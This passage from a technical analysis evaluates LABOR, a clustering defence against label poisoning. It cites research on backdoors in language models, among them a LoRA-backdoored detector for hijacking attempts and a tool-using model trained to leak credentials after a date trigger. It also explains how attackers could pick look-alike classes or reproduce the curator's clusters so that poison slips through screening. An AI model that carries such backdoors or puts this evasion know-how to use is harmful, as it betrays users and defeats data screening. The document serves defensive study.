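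Suppose a cluster contains 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% other images, and the reviewer mistakes one cat in ten for a dog and one dog in ten for a cat. The reviewer then counts 57% cats and 33% dogs on average. This shrinks the gap from 30 points to 24 and raises the number of images needed for 95% confidence from about 24 to about 40. In general, if the reviewer confuses two classes at the same rate e in both directions, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e.

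Labeling more images from a cluster helps only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent and the correct class still gets the most labels. A reviewer who mistakes most deer for horses will become more certain of the wrong label with every image. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports this effect in a language model that repeatedly checked work against a list of criteria. A majority vote came close to perfect accuracy on the 80.2% of criteria that the model usually judged correctly, but more votes made the wrong verdict more likely on the other 19.8%. A curator who suspects this problem should ask a second person instead of showing the first person more images.

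### Stopping early

Inspecting a fixed number of images per cluster wastes effort on easy clusters. If the reviewer plans to look at 15 images and the first eight are all frogs, the other seven cannot change the majority. The reviewer can therefore stop as soon as any class reaches eight and assign the same tag as after all 15. At 80% purity, this takes about ten images on average. Li and Li applied the same idea to votes by language models and saved 28% to 30% of 16 planned calls without changing any result.

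A reviewer who doesn't need to reproduce the result of a fixed sample can save more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model vote repeatedly on each step of a long puzzle until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes. They based this rule on the sequential probability ratio test, a classical method for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. If the right answer has probability p, all wrong answers agree, and the required lead is d, the right answer wins with probability

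P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d).

The average number of draws is d(2P − 1) / (2p − 1), a standard result for this kind of race. The table compares a fixed sample of 15 images with a required lead of four. Both calculations assume the worst case, in which there is only one rival class.

| Purity | Accuracy with 15 images | Accuracy with a lead of four | Average number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.0 |
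| 80% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| 70% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 60% | 78.7% | 83.5% | 13.4 |

At 80% purity, the adaptive rule is as accurate as inspecting 15 images per cluster but needs fewer than seven on average. Ten clusters therefore take about 66 images instead of 150. The reviewer usually stops after four or six images in purer clusters and keeps going in mixed ones, without needing to know beforehand which are mixed. The rule has no upper limit on images, so it makes sense to set one and treat any cluster that reaches it as too mixed to tag.

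The table also shows a weakness of the rule: a lead of four gives 99.6% accuracy only if the purity really is 80%. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, developed a rule that keeps the risk of a wrong answer below a chosen limit δ whatever the purity, as long as one class is the most common. After each draw, the reviewer takes the counts of the two most frequent classes. If the larger count is s and the two add up to m, the reviewer stops when

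(m + 1) × C(m, s) / 2^m ≤ δ / (K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and a 5% risk per cluster, the reviewer can stop after 12 images if they all match. With one image from a second class it takes 16, and with two images from the same second class it takes 20. To hold the risk to 5% for all ten clusters together, δ has to be 0.5% for each, and the reviewer needs at least 15 matching images.

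This rule therefore requires more images for clear cases than the 5 to 10 that Luo and colleagues suggest for uniform clusters. The extra images make it less likely that a closely split cluster will look one-sided by chance. If a cluster is split evenly between two classes, five randomly chosen images will all belong to the same class one time in 16.

Near-ties still take a very large number of draws to resolve. In simulations with a 1% risk of error, Jain and colleagues needed 218 draws on average when the class shares were 50%, 25% and 25%. When the two largest classes had 35% and 33%, they needed more than 33,000. A CIFAR-10 cluster has about 5,000 images, so inspecting every image would be quicker.

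### Deciding which clusters to inspect more

As rules of thumb, Luo and colleagues inspect more images in large or varied clusters and give priority to clusters that contain a larger share of the dataset, because a wrong label there affects more items. If more than 80% of the inspected images in a cluster have the same class, the whole cluster automatically gets that label. They also mention weighting the feedback on high-priority clusters "up to 70%", but do not explain what the weight applies to.

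The 80% threshold is stricter than it looks. With five images, exceeding 80% requires all five, which happens only 33% of the time in a cluster with 80% purity. With 15 images, it requires at least 13, which happens 40% of the time. Most clusters of typical quality would fail this test and need further inspection, although their tags would nearly always be right.

Another difficulty is that the curator is supposed to inspect fewer images in uniform clusters, but can't know which clusters are uniform before looking at them. When poison is rare, nearly all the supplied labels are right, so a cluster in which 90% of them agree is probably pure. The labels can even show which class is largest when two are close in size. In a cluster of 5,000 images split 45% to 40%, the larger class has 250 more images than the other. The white-square attack, which spread 500 false labels over the whole dataset,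 would probably not change the order. But an attacker who put 250 false labels on images of the larger class in that cluster could erase its lead. It is therefore safer to use the labels to decide which clusters need more inspection than to rely on them instead of inspecting.

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) presents a method that needs no supplied labels and has a mathematical guarantee. Active learning means choosing which items a person should label so that fewer labels are needed. The method starts with a tree of clusters, in which each cluster splits into two smaller ones, down to single items. At first, the whole dataset is treated as one cluster, and a person labels random items from it. Each label also counts for the smaller clusters that contain the item.

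The program uses these answers to calculate a confidence interval for the share of each class in each cluster. If a cluster turns out to be mixed and its two parts look purer, the program replaces it with the parts. It chooses the next items mainly from large clusters that may still contain many errors, so the person sees few further items from a cluster once it has proved nearly pure. When the budget runs out, the program gives each cluster the most common label among its inspected items.

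The method accepts a label for a cluster once the confidence intervals show that this label produces less than twice as many errors as any alternative. This avoids the 900-image problem because the label doesn't have to be the most common class. In a cluster split 45% to 40%, the two labels are wrong for 55% and 60% of the items, so either is acceptable.

Suppose the tree can be cut into m clusters so that labeling every item with its cluster's most common class gets a share ε of the items wrong. Dasgupta and Hsu proved that their method will, with high probability, get at most a share 3ε + η wrong, where η is an extra margin that the user chooses. The number of labels needed is proportional to m / η, apart from a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the size of the dataset. They proved this for the version that samples clusters in proportion to their size, and they argue that the version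 that concentrates on impure clusters can't do much worse.

In an experiment with 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the method needed only 400 labels to find a division into about 50 clusters with an error of about 12%. That is an average of eight labels per cluster, similar to what Luo and colleagues recommend for uniform clusters. The guarantee is much looser than this result because, for a 12% division, it only ensures an error below 36% plus the margin. After the easy clusters were done, most of the remaining labels went to digits hard to tell apart, such as 3, 5 and 8.

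## How the clusters are made and how accurate they are

The number of images a reviewer has to inspect depends on how pure the clusters are, and purity depends mostly on how a program describes the images before grouping them. Raw pixels are a poor description because shifting a photograph of a frog slightly to one side changes almost every pixel, even though the frog is the same. Programs therefore use a neural network to compute features, which are numbers that stay about the same when the picture shifts or changes colour.

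### Learning features without labels

Luo and colleagues used MoCo (Momentum Contrast) for most of their image tests. MoCo is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images by matching altered versions of the same picture.

MoCo makes two views of an image, for example by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colours. The network turns one view into a list of 128 numbers, and a slowly changing copy of the network does the same with the other view. The program compares the first list with the second and with 4,096 stored lists from other images, then adjusts the network so that lists from the same image become more alike and lists from different images become less alike. After each step, the copy's weights move 1% of the way towards the network's, and the newest lists replace the oldest stored ones.

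Let s be the similarity between the two views, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the similarities between the first view and the stored ones. Training reduces the penalty

−ln [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …) ],

where τ is a constant that Luo and colleagues set to 0.1. If all 4,096 stored views have a similarity of 0, the penalty is 3.35 when the two matching views have a similarity of 0.5, and 0.41 when they have a similarity of 0.9.

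Frog photographs tend to get similar features, even though nothing in this procedure refers to frogs, because two crops of one frog photograph share shapes and textures that also occur in others. The training partly counteracts this, because the network also learns to push away stored views that show the same kind of object as the new image. In a set with ten equal classes, these make up about 410 of the 4,096 stored views.

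### From features to clusters

Luo and colleagues describe MoCo as a clustering algorithm, but it only produces features. *Converge to Surprise* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) lists it among methods that need a separate step to turn features into clusters. Luo and colleagues do not say how they did this step. The usual choice is k-means, which looks for the cluster centres that minimise the sum of squared distances between items and their nearest centres.

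K-means can settle on a set of centres when a quite different set would be better, so its result depends on where the centres start. When Luo and colleagues used k-means, they chose the starting centres with k-means++, which tends to place them far apart.

Clusters can still be impure. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, applied k-means to contrastive features of CIFAR-10 images and asked for ten clusters. Each class has 5,000 training images, but the clusters ranged from 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, so the largest was less than 50% pure. Larger clusters were generally less pure. The results also varied between runs. Wang and colleagues picked out one small cluster each time, which was usually fairly pure, but in some runs only about 20% of it belonged to one class. A curator can reduce this risk by running k-means many times and keeping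 the result with the smallest total distance, which requires no labels.

For sound, text and network traffic, Luo and colleagues used k-means without MoCo. K-means still needs numbers as input. A program can describe a sound clip by the strength of each frequency band at each moment, and a text by how often each word occurs. The traffic data already contain 79 measurements per record, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. K-means adds up squared differences over all measurements, so a measurement with large values, such as a time in microseconds, can outweigh the others unless the program rescales them first.

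### How clustering accuracy is computed

In the toy example with airplanes, ships and birds, the best matching of clusters to classes was easy to see. In general, let n(c, k) be the number of items of class k in cluster c, let N be the total number of items, and let m(c) be the class matched to cluster c. Clustering accuracy is then

the largest possible value of [the sum of n(c, m(c)) over all clusters c] / N.

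Ten clusters have 3,628,800 possible matchings, and 200 clusters have far too many to try. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best matching without trying them all.

Clustering accuracy can be high even when one class has no cluster of its own. Suppose that seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes each have a perfect cluster of 5,000 images, cats and dogs share an eighth cluster of 10,000, and trucks are split evenly between the last two. The best matching gets 35,000 images right in the perfect clusters, 5,000 in the shared cluster and 2,500 in one of the truck clusters. The accuracy is 42,500 / 50,000, or 85%, which is higher than the 82.5% that Luo and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. But if the reviewer tags the shared cluster "cat", every correctly labelled dog image in the dataset will have a label that differs from its cluster's tag.

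Splitting the trucks between two clusters does no harm, because a reviewer can tag both "truck". It also doesn't lower average purity, which is 90% in this example. Average purity equals clustering accuracy whenever each cluster has a different most common class.

A curator doesn't have the true classes but can estimate average purity from the inspected images. If 12 of 15 images from a cluster are frogs, the estimated purity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. This interval is too wide to be much use for judging a single cluster. With 15 images from each of ten equally large clusters, the estimate of average purity is accurate to within about six percentage points. The supplied labels would give a more precise estimate, but an attacker can't distort the estimate from inspected images by changing labels.

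### How accurate LABOR's clusters were

The table compares the clustering accuracies that Luo and colleagues report with the accuracy of ordinary classifiers that they trained with labels.

| Data | Method | Clustering accuracy | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 82.50% | 93.57% |
| MNIST | MoCo | 82.50% | 99.87% |
| COVID_CT | MoCo | 84.30% | 91.37% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | MoCo v2 | 69.96% | 85.07% (poisoned data) |
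| Spoken digits | k-means | 85.87% | 88.32% |
| Consumer complaints | k-means | 78.30% | 81.26% |
| IMDB reviews | k-means | 86.37% | 90.40% |
| Network traffic | k-means | 89.81% | 96.71% |

On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues also tried k-means instead of MoCo and got 75.60%. This slightly lowered the cleansed model's clean accuracy, from 92.70% to 92.30%.

The figure for network traffic is less impressive than it looks, because about 80% of the records in the full dataset are harmless. A program that put everything in one cluster would score 80%. On COVID_CT, the same program would score 57%.

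Without labels, k-means did surprisingly well on sound and text, coming within about four points of a classifier trained with them. Film reviews can be grouped in many ways, for example by genre, and nothing in k-means makes it separate praise from criticism. The results may be this high because k-means worked on features from a network that had already learned the task from the supplied labels. If so, false labels could influence the clusters, and the clusters would no longer be an independent check on the labels. Luo and colleagues do not say which features they used, so anyone repeating these tests has to guess.

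### What better clustering can achieve

Clustering of ordinary photographs has become much more accurate. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (Baydar and Akbas, 2025) reports 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that accuracy, about 350 of the 50,000 training images would be in the wrong cluster, compared with 8,750 at 82.5%. Better clustering than LABOR's already existed when LABOR came out. Baydar and Akbas list SCAN, a 2020 method, at 88.3%.

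The clustering method, ICCE, uses general image features that a network called DINOv2 had already learned from 142 million unlabelled images, rather than learning features from the dataset it has to sort. ICCE finds the images whose features are most similar to each image's, then trains 50 small classifiers to put similar images in the same cluster. The classifiers produce somewhat different clusterings, which ICCE combines into one. Finally, it trains a single classifier on the combined result.

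A newer method starts from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and adds information about how neighbouring parts of an image relate to each other (Li, Jiu and colleagues, 2026, *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings*).

| Dataset | Luo and colleagues | Baydar and Akbas | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
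| CIFAR-100 | not tested | 88.1% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 70.0% | 89.0% | not tested |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | not tested | 70.4% | 67.9% |

(The two sets of 200 ImageNet classes may differ. For CIFAR-100, the abstract by Baydar and Akbas gives 89%, but their detailed results give 88.1%.)

The newer method scores lower, probably because of the features it starts from. An earlier method, TURTLE, reached 87.1% on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2 features, according to Baydar and Akbas, but only 63.4% with CLIP features, according to Li and colleagues. A curator who wants purer clusters should therefore try a better feature extractor before a more advanced clustering algorithm.

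For the full ImageNet, about 30% of the images end up in the wrong cluster even with excellent features. Baydar and Akbas also trained their system with perfect information about which images belonged to the same class, though not what the classes were, and it reached only 81.2% accuracy.

### Fine distinctions and unusual data

Contrastive learning does much worse when the classes look alike. Zhong, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent*, list accuracies for MoCo, a contrastive method, of 10.2% on bird species, 11.5% on dog breeds and 8.0% on types of car. Tagging would not work with clusters that poor, because in most of them no class would come close to a majority.

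Their own method starts from written guidelines about which details matter, such as tail shape and wing colour for birds. A model that can process both images and text describes these details in each image. Another model turns the descriptions (in some versions together with the image) into features, which k-means groups into clusters. A curator usually knows what distinguishes the classes, so writing such guidelines should be easy. The method still put about a quarter of the images in the wrong cluster, with an accuracy of 72.9% on the birds, 75.1% on the dogs and 74.6% on the cars.

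Some labels have little to do with what the features capture. Li and colleagues tested features by picking two images from one class and a third from another, then checking whether the features of the first two were closer together. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their improved CLIP features were right 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 61.5% when the classes were facial expressions and 59.0% when they were the number of objects in a scene. A photograph of a happy face and one of a sad face, for example, both mainly show a face. Clusters made from these features can't be used to check labels of this kind.

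There is little evidence on medical images. Luo and colleagues' 84.30% on COVID_CT comes from about 800 scans in two classes, and neither Baydar and Akbas nor Li and colleagues used medical datasets. Scans of sick and healthy patients show the same organs and may differ only in a small area, so clustering them could be more like clustering the bird species than clustering CIFAR-10.

### More clusters than classes

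A curator can also ask for more clusters than there are classes. Splitting a cluster raises average purity if the parts have different most common classes and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If every image is its own cluster, purity is 100%, but the reviewer has to look at every image.

Results by Baydar and Akbas show how much this can help. CIFAR-20 has the same images as CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes merged into 20 broader ones. One of these, outdoor scenes, includes clouds, forests, mountains and the sea, which look quite different. Accuracy was 74.2% with 20 clusters and 88.1% with 100 clusters matched to the original classes. If a reviewer tagged each of those 100 clusters with its broader class, at least 88.1% of the images would have the right tag. This 14-point improvement would require five times as many tags.

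The table below shows how the trade-off might look for CIFAR-10. It assumes equally large clusters and, for illustration, that going from 10 to 100 clusters raises purity from 80% to 90%. The real increase depends on the features. The majority formula gives the expected number of images in wrongly tagged clusters.

| | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Images per cluster | 5,000 | 500 |
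| Assumed purity | 80% | 90% |
| Images inspected per cluster | 15 | 7 |
| Images inspected in total | 150 | 700 |
| Expected number of images in wrongly tagged clusters | about 210 | about 140 |
| Images outside their cluster's most common class | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Inspecting 550 more images would halve the number of images in the wrong kind of cluster, which is worthwhile if purity really rises by ten points. The reviewer can look at fewer images per cluster because the clusters are purer and a wrong tag now affects 500 images instead of 5,000.

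Using more clusters is much less worthwhile if it barely raises purity. When a network gives cats and dogs nearly the same features, small clusters mix them just as large ones do. There is also almost nothing to gain when the features are good enough for 99% accuracy with ten clusters. A curator can test whether smaller clusters help by splitting one mixed cluster into ten and inspecting a few images from each part before splitting the rest.

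### When the number of classes is unknown

The curator normally knows the number of classes from the list of labels, but that number isn't always a good guide to how many clusters to use. A dataset may contain images that belong to none of the classes, and a single class may cover things that look very different, like the outdoor scenes in CIFAR-20. Too many clusters is safer than too few, because extra clusters take the reviewer some time to check, while too few force different classes together.

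Some programs determine the number of clusters automatically. Zhang and Liu make two views of each image that have no pixels in common, one from the white squares of a chessboard pattern and one from the black squares. A network sorts each view into one of up to 64 clusters. If a cluster receives a share p of all views, two unrelated views would both land in it with probability p². Training favours clusters that receive both views of an image more often than that, and unneeded clusters gradually empty.

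On three datasets with ten classes each, the program produced an average of 10.1 to 11.2 clusters. Accuracy was 97.9% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with the 82.5% that Luo and colleagues got when they supplied the number of classes. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, accuracy was only 64.1%. Zhang and Liu report that the method also does less well on more complicated images, such as CIFAR-10.

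Other programs produce far too many clusters. Zhong and colleagues applied HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions in the features, to 13,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and got 7,034 clusters, counting each image that fit nowhere as its own cluster. The clusters were almost perfectly pure but contained fewer than two images on average, so tagging them would take about as much work as looking through the whole dataset.

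Zhong and colleagues then had a language model decide which clusters to merge, which left 251. For each image, they calculated the share of its cluster that belongs to the same class as the image, then averaged these shares over all images. Purity is always at least as high as this average. Merging lowered the average from 99.7% to 93.5%, while k-means with ten clusters, the correct number, scored 98.6%. But on photographs of playing cards grouped by number, the 151 merged clusters scored 90.6%, while k-means with 13 clusters scored 81.1%.

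Inspecting a few images per cluster makes little sense when most classes are tiny. Zhong and colleagues built a product catalogue with 10,756 items in 4,952 groups, and 78.7% of the groups had only one or two items. A reviewer who checked two items per group would have seen every item in those small groups.

### Poisoning the clustering itself

False labels can't influence the clusters, but altered images might, because MoCo learns its features from the suspect images. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*. Contrastive learning strengthens whatever the two views of an image share. That is usually the object, but it can also be a trigger that survives the cropping and recolouring.

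The main test used ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The resulting system put 88.4% of clean test images in the right cluster, but only 73.3% of images with a trigger, so checking its accuracy on clean images would not have revealed the attack. The damage was much greater on two harder datasets, where accuracy on triggered images fell to about 10%.

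This conflicts somewhat with the result of Huang and colleagues, whose label-free defence withstood a trigger designed to defeat it. But it doesn't show that LABOR would fail. Zhou and colleagues measured where triggered test images ended up, not whether comparing poisoned training images with their labels would catch them. LABOR would still flag a poisoned frog that had been moved into a cluster of birds. Zhou and colleagues also poisoned at least 5% of the images, while most of the LABOR tests used about 1%.

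Training the poisoned system to imitate a second clustering system, which had been trained only on clean data, repaired much of the damage. This step used a clean subset of about 10% of the dataset and raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%. A LABOR user has no such subset, and checking 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by hand to create one would take far more work than tagging the clusters.

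A simpler precaution is to use a feature extractor that someone else trained earlier on separate, trusted data, and to leave it unchanged. The suspect images then can't alter the extractor, so a trigger matters only if the extractor already responds to it. When Zhou and colleagues added triggers to test images for a system trained on clean data, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%. Poisoned images could still shift the centres that k-means computes, but usually not far if they make up 1% of the data. Extractors such as DINOv2 also produce much purer clusters of ordinary photographs, which is another reason to prefer one to training MoCo on the suspect data.

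However, the extractor itself has to be trustworthy, and nobody can check 142 million training images by hand. An attacker can also use a public extractor to test altered images until it gives them the wrong features. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' simulation didn't have the defender's network, but an attacker would have access to it if the curator used a well-known extractor. Clustering the data with two unrelated extractors and comparing the results would make such an attack harder, but the curator would need two sets of clusters tagged. Zhou and colleagues did not test clustering with features from large pretrained networks, so it is still unclear how well this precaution works against an attacker who expects it.

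## How clustering errors become false alarms and missed poisons

When a clean image lands in the wrong cluster, the program flags it by mistake, producing a false positive. The program can also miss a poisoned image that lands in the wrong cluster. Two formulas give the expected numbers of false positives and misses, assuming that every cluster has the right tag and that the classifier reproduces the training labels.

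### The two formulas

Suppose that a training set has N items in K classes, that M of the items are poisoned, and that the clustering accuracy is p. The program flags a clean frog in every cluster except the frog cluster, so the expected number of false positives is

(1 − p) × (N − M).

A poisoned frog with the label "airplane" is harder to hide. The program flags it in the frog cluster, but also in the bird cluster and the ship cluster, because none of those tags is "airplane". Only the airplane cluster conceals it. If misplaced images spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong clusters, the expected number of misses is

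M × (1 − p) / (K − 1).

For the white-square attack on CIFAR-10, N is 50,000, M is 500 and p is 0.825, so the formulas give about 8,660 false positives and 10 misses. Clustering errors cause 17.5% of the clean images to be flagged but only 2% of the poisoned ones to be missed, because a wrongly clustered poisoned image escapes only if it lands in the one wrong cluster, out of nine, that matches its false label. At an accuracy of 99.3%, which the best current clustering reaches on these images, the formulas give about 350 false positives and less than one miss.

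### Why most suspects are clean

Even a small error rate produces many false positives when nearly all the data is clean. The table applies the formulas to a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Clustering accuracy | Clean images flagged | Poisoned images flagged | Share of suspects that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 82.5% | 8,140 | 3,432 | 30% |
| 1% | 82.5% | 8,660 | 490 | 5% |
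| 0.1% | 82.5% | 8,740 | 49 | 0.6% |
| 7% | 99.3% | 330 | 3,497 | 91% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 350 | 500 | 59% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 350 | 50 | 13% |

As a rule of thumb, half of the suspects are poisoned when the poisoning rate equals the clustering error, 1 − p. Below that rate, most suspects are clean. At 82.5% accuracy, the attacker would have to poison about one image in six before most suspects were poisoned.

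A curator can therefore learn almost nothing from the length of the list about whether an attack happened. At 82.5% accuracy, an untouched dataset would produce 8,750 suspects, and one with 500 poisoned images would produce about 9,150. A one-point change in clustering accuracy would change the length of the list more than the attack does.

### Where the misses concentrate

The miss rate depends heavily on the number of classes. With two classes, a misplaced poisoned item always lands in the target label's cluster, because that is the only wrong cluster, so the miss rate is 1 − p. At the 86.37% accuracy that Luo and colleagues report for the IMDB film reviews, about 34 of the 250 poisoned reviews would stay in the training set.

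With more classes, the errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose that 30% of the cats end up in the dog cluster and almost none in the ship cluster. If the attacker labels 500 poisoned cats "ship", the program catches nearly all of them, but if the attacker labels them "dog", it misses about 150. The attacker chooses both classes and can easily guess which pairs look alike.

An attacker who poisons images from every class can still hide more poison by choosing the right target. If the classes are equally large, the miss rate averaged over all possible targets is (1 − p)/(K − 1), however the errors are distributed. But the miss rate for one target is the share of all other classes' images that fall in clusters tagged with that target's label, so a large, mixed cluster hides more poison than a small, pure one. In the clusterings by Wang and colleagues, the largest cluster had more than 10,000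 images, at most 5,000 of which could belong to one class. At least 5,000 therefore came from the 45,000 images in the other classes. If the target label matched this cluster's tag, the cluster would hide at least 11% of the poison, or about 56 images out of 500.

A more capable attacker could choose which individual images to poison. At 82.5% accuracy, each CIFAR-10 cluster contains about 875 images from other classes. If the attacker can reproduce the curator's clusters, for instance because both use the same public feature extractor, they only need to poison some of the 875 such images in the target's cluster. None of the poisoned images would appear on the list. Better clustering helps here too, since at 99.3% accuracy the cluster contains only about 35 such images.

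Images of this kind may make weaker poison, though. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) includes a test of dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-100. A small patch had an attack success rate of 69% with 25 randomly chosen poisoned images, but only 7% with 25 images chosen because models tend to misclassify them during training. The paper attributes this to models relying most on the trigger when the false label is otherwise hard to learn. If a cat labeled "dog" already looks like a dog, the model can learn the label partly from the cat's appearance and relies less on the trigger. The same effect should weaken the poisoned images that LABOR misses by chance, which are in the target's cluster because they resemble the target class.

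### How few poisoned samples are enough

Whether ten misses matter depends on how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) looked for the lowest poisoning rates that still gave roughly 90% attack success on CIFAR-10. A 3×3-pixel patch needed 50 images and reached 99.92%. Changing a single pixel took 250 images, and the warping attack WaNet took 2,500 to reach 84%. When all 50 patched images came from one source class, the backdoor worked on 92% of that class and 54% of the other classes' images, so an attacker who exploits one pair of look-alike classes loses little effectiveness.

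Backdooring a text classifier can take even fewer poisoned samples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) adapted a small language model to detect user messages that try to hijack an AI system. The training set had 546 clean messages, to which Lelle added hijacking attempts that began with a reference to an internet standard and were labeled "benign". Ten of these had almost no effect, but 25 produced an attack success rate of 100%. A larger model reached 58% with five and was close to its maximum with 15. If a curator cleans a dataset once for several models, a handful of missed poisons that does nothing to a small model could therefore be enough to backdoor a larger one.

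Adding more clean data doesn't necessarily weaken a poisoning attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

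The number of poisoned samples needed to implant a backdoor depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a model that operates software tools to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. LABOR, as it stands, couldn't screen the training data for such models, because they generate text and have no fixed classes. But the results suggest that a curator should track the number of poisoned samples that survive screening rather than their share of the dataset.

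An attacker who knows the miss rate can compensate by inserting more poison. The next table shows how many poisoned samples the attacker must insert for 50 to remain after cleansing. Fifty were enough for the small patch on CIFAR-10.

| Situation | Miss rate | Poisoned samples needed for 50 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 82.5% accuracy, errors spread evenly | 1.9% | about 2,570 |
| Two classes, 86.4% accuracy | 13.6% | about 370 |
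| Look-alike pair, 30% of the source class in the target's cluster | 30% | about 170 |
| Ten classes, 99.3% accuracy, errors spread evenly | 0.08% | over 64,000 |

In the first case the attacker has to poison about 5% of CIFAR-10, which is a lot for someone who contributes only part of the data. In the last case the attacker would need more images than the dataset contains. LABOR therefore protects well when there are many distinct classes and the clusters are accurate, but much less well when there are two classes or the attacker can use a look-alike pair.

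No number of surviving poisoned samples is safe in every case. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can implant a backdoor in some kinds of model under stated conditions, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual clean samples. This result is theoretical, and the practical attacks above needed more poisoned samples.

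### What one wrong tag does

Suppose the reviewer tags the frog cluster "bird" by mistake. If the cluster has 5,000 images and 82.5% of them are frogs, the right tag would have made the program flag the 875 other images as suspects. The wrong tag would make it flag all 4,125 frogs and most of the other images, about 4,900 in total.

The program also flags the remaining 875 frogs, because they are scattered over clusters with other tags. No cluster has the tag "frog" any more, so every correctly labelled frog leaves the training set. The new model cannot learn the class, and its clean accuracy drops by about ten points. This error is easy to notice, because a curator who counts the deletions by label will see that one class has vanished.

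Most wrong tags don't help the attacker. A poisoned frog labelled "airplane" is still a suspect in a cluster tagged "bird". The exception is when a cluster is wrongly tagged with the target label. If the attacker has spread 500 poisoned images over nine classes, about 46 of them are frogs in the frog cluster. Tagging that cluster "airplane" would keep all 46 and delete every clean frog, so almost all the frogs in the new training set would be poisoned. Those 46 are close to the 50 images that were enough for an attack with a small patch. A reviewer is unlikely to mistake frogs for airplanes but could well mistake cats for dogs, and an attacker can choose the target label with that in mind.

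The clean accuracy results suggest that most of LABOR's tags were right. In the ImageNet test with 200 classes, losing one class would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. Luo and colleagues report a total drop of 1.4 points, so at most about three classes could have been lost. The worst-case estimate for 15 inspected images per cluster was about ten wrong tags.

### LABOR's lists are shorter than they should be

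Luo and colleagues report how many items LABOR deleted in each test, along with clustering accuracies. The table compares the deletion counts with what the two formulas give for those accuracies.

| Test | Poisoned items | Clustering accuracy | Suspects expected | Suspects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 500 | 82.50% | 9,150 | 5,253 |
| MNIST, white square | 600 | 82.50% | 10,980 | 6,128 |
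| Spoken digits, noise | 1,000 | 85.87% | 2,450 | 1,473 |
| Consumer complaints, words | 3,000 | 78.30% | 24,140 | 6,389 |
| IMDB reviews, words | 250 | 86.37% | 3,590 | 576 |
| ImageNet-200, ISSBA | 10,000 | 69.96% | 37,020 | 28,579 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5,000 | 82.50% | 12,780 | 5,327 |

Every reported number is well below the expected one, and the IMDB number is less than a sixth of what is expected. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LABOR deletes many clean items and attribute this to imperfect clustering, but they don't explain why it deletes so many fewer than expected.

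One possible explanation is that the classifier makes the same mistakes as the clustering. If the classifier mistakes a frog for a bird and the frog is in the bird cluster, the program doesn't flag it. This explanation is less plausible for MNIST than for IMDB. On MNIST, the classifier would have to misclassify at least 7% of the clean training digits in this way, but it classified 99.78% of the test digits correctly, and a network normally does at least as well on its training data. On IMDB, the classifier was about 90% accurate, and the explanation is especially plausible if k-means used features from that classifier.

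Clusters can also be purer than their accuracy suggests if two of them share the same most common class, but that probably didn't happen here. Some other class would have had no cluster of its own, so LABOR would have deleted all of it, and clean accuracy on MNIST would have fallen by about ten points instead of less than one.

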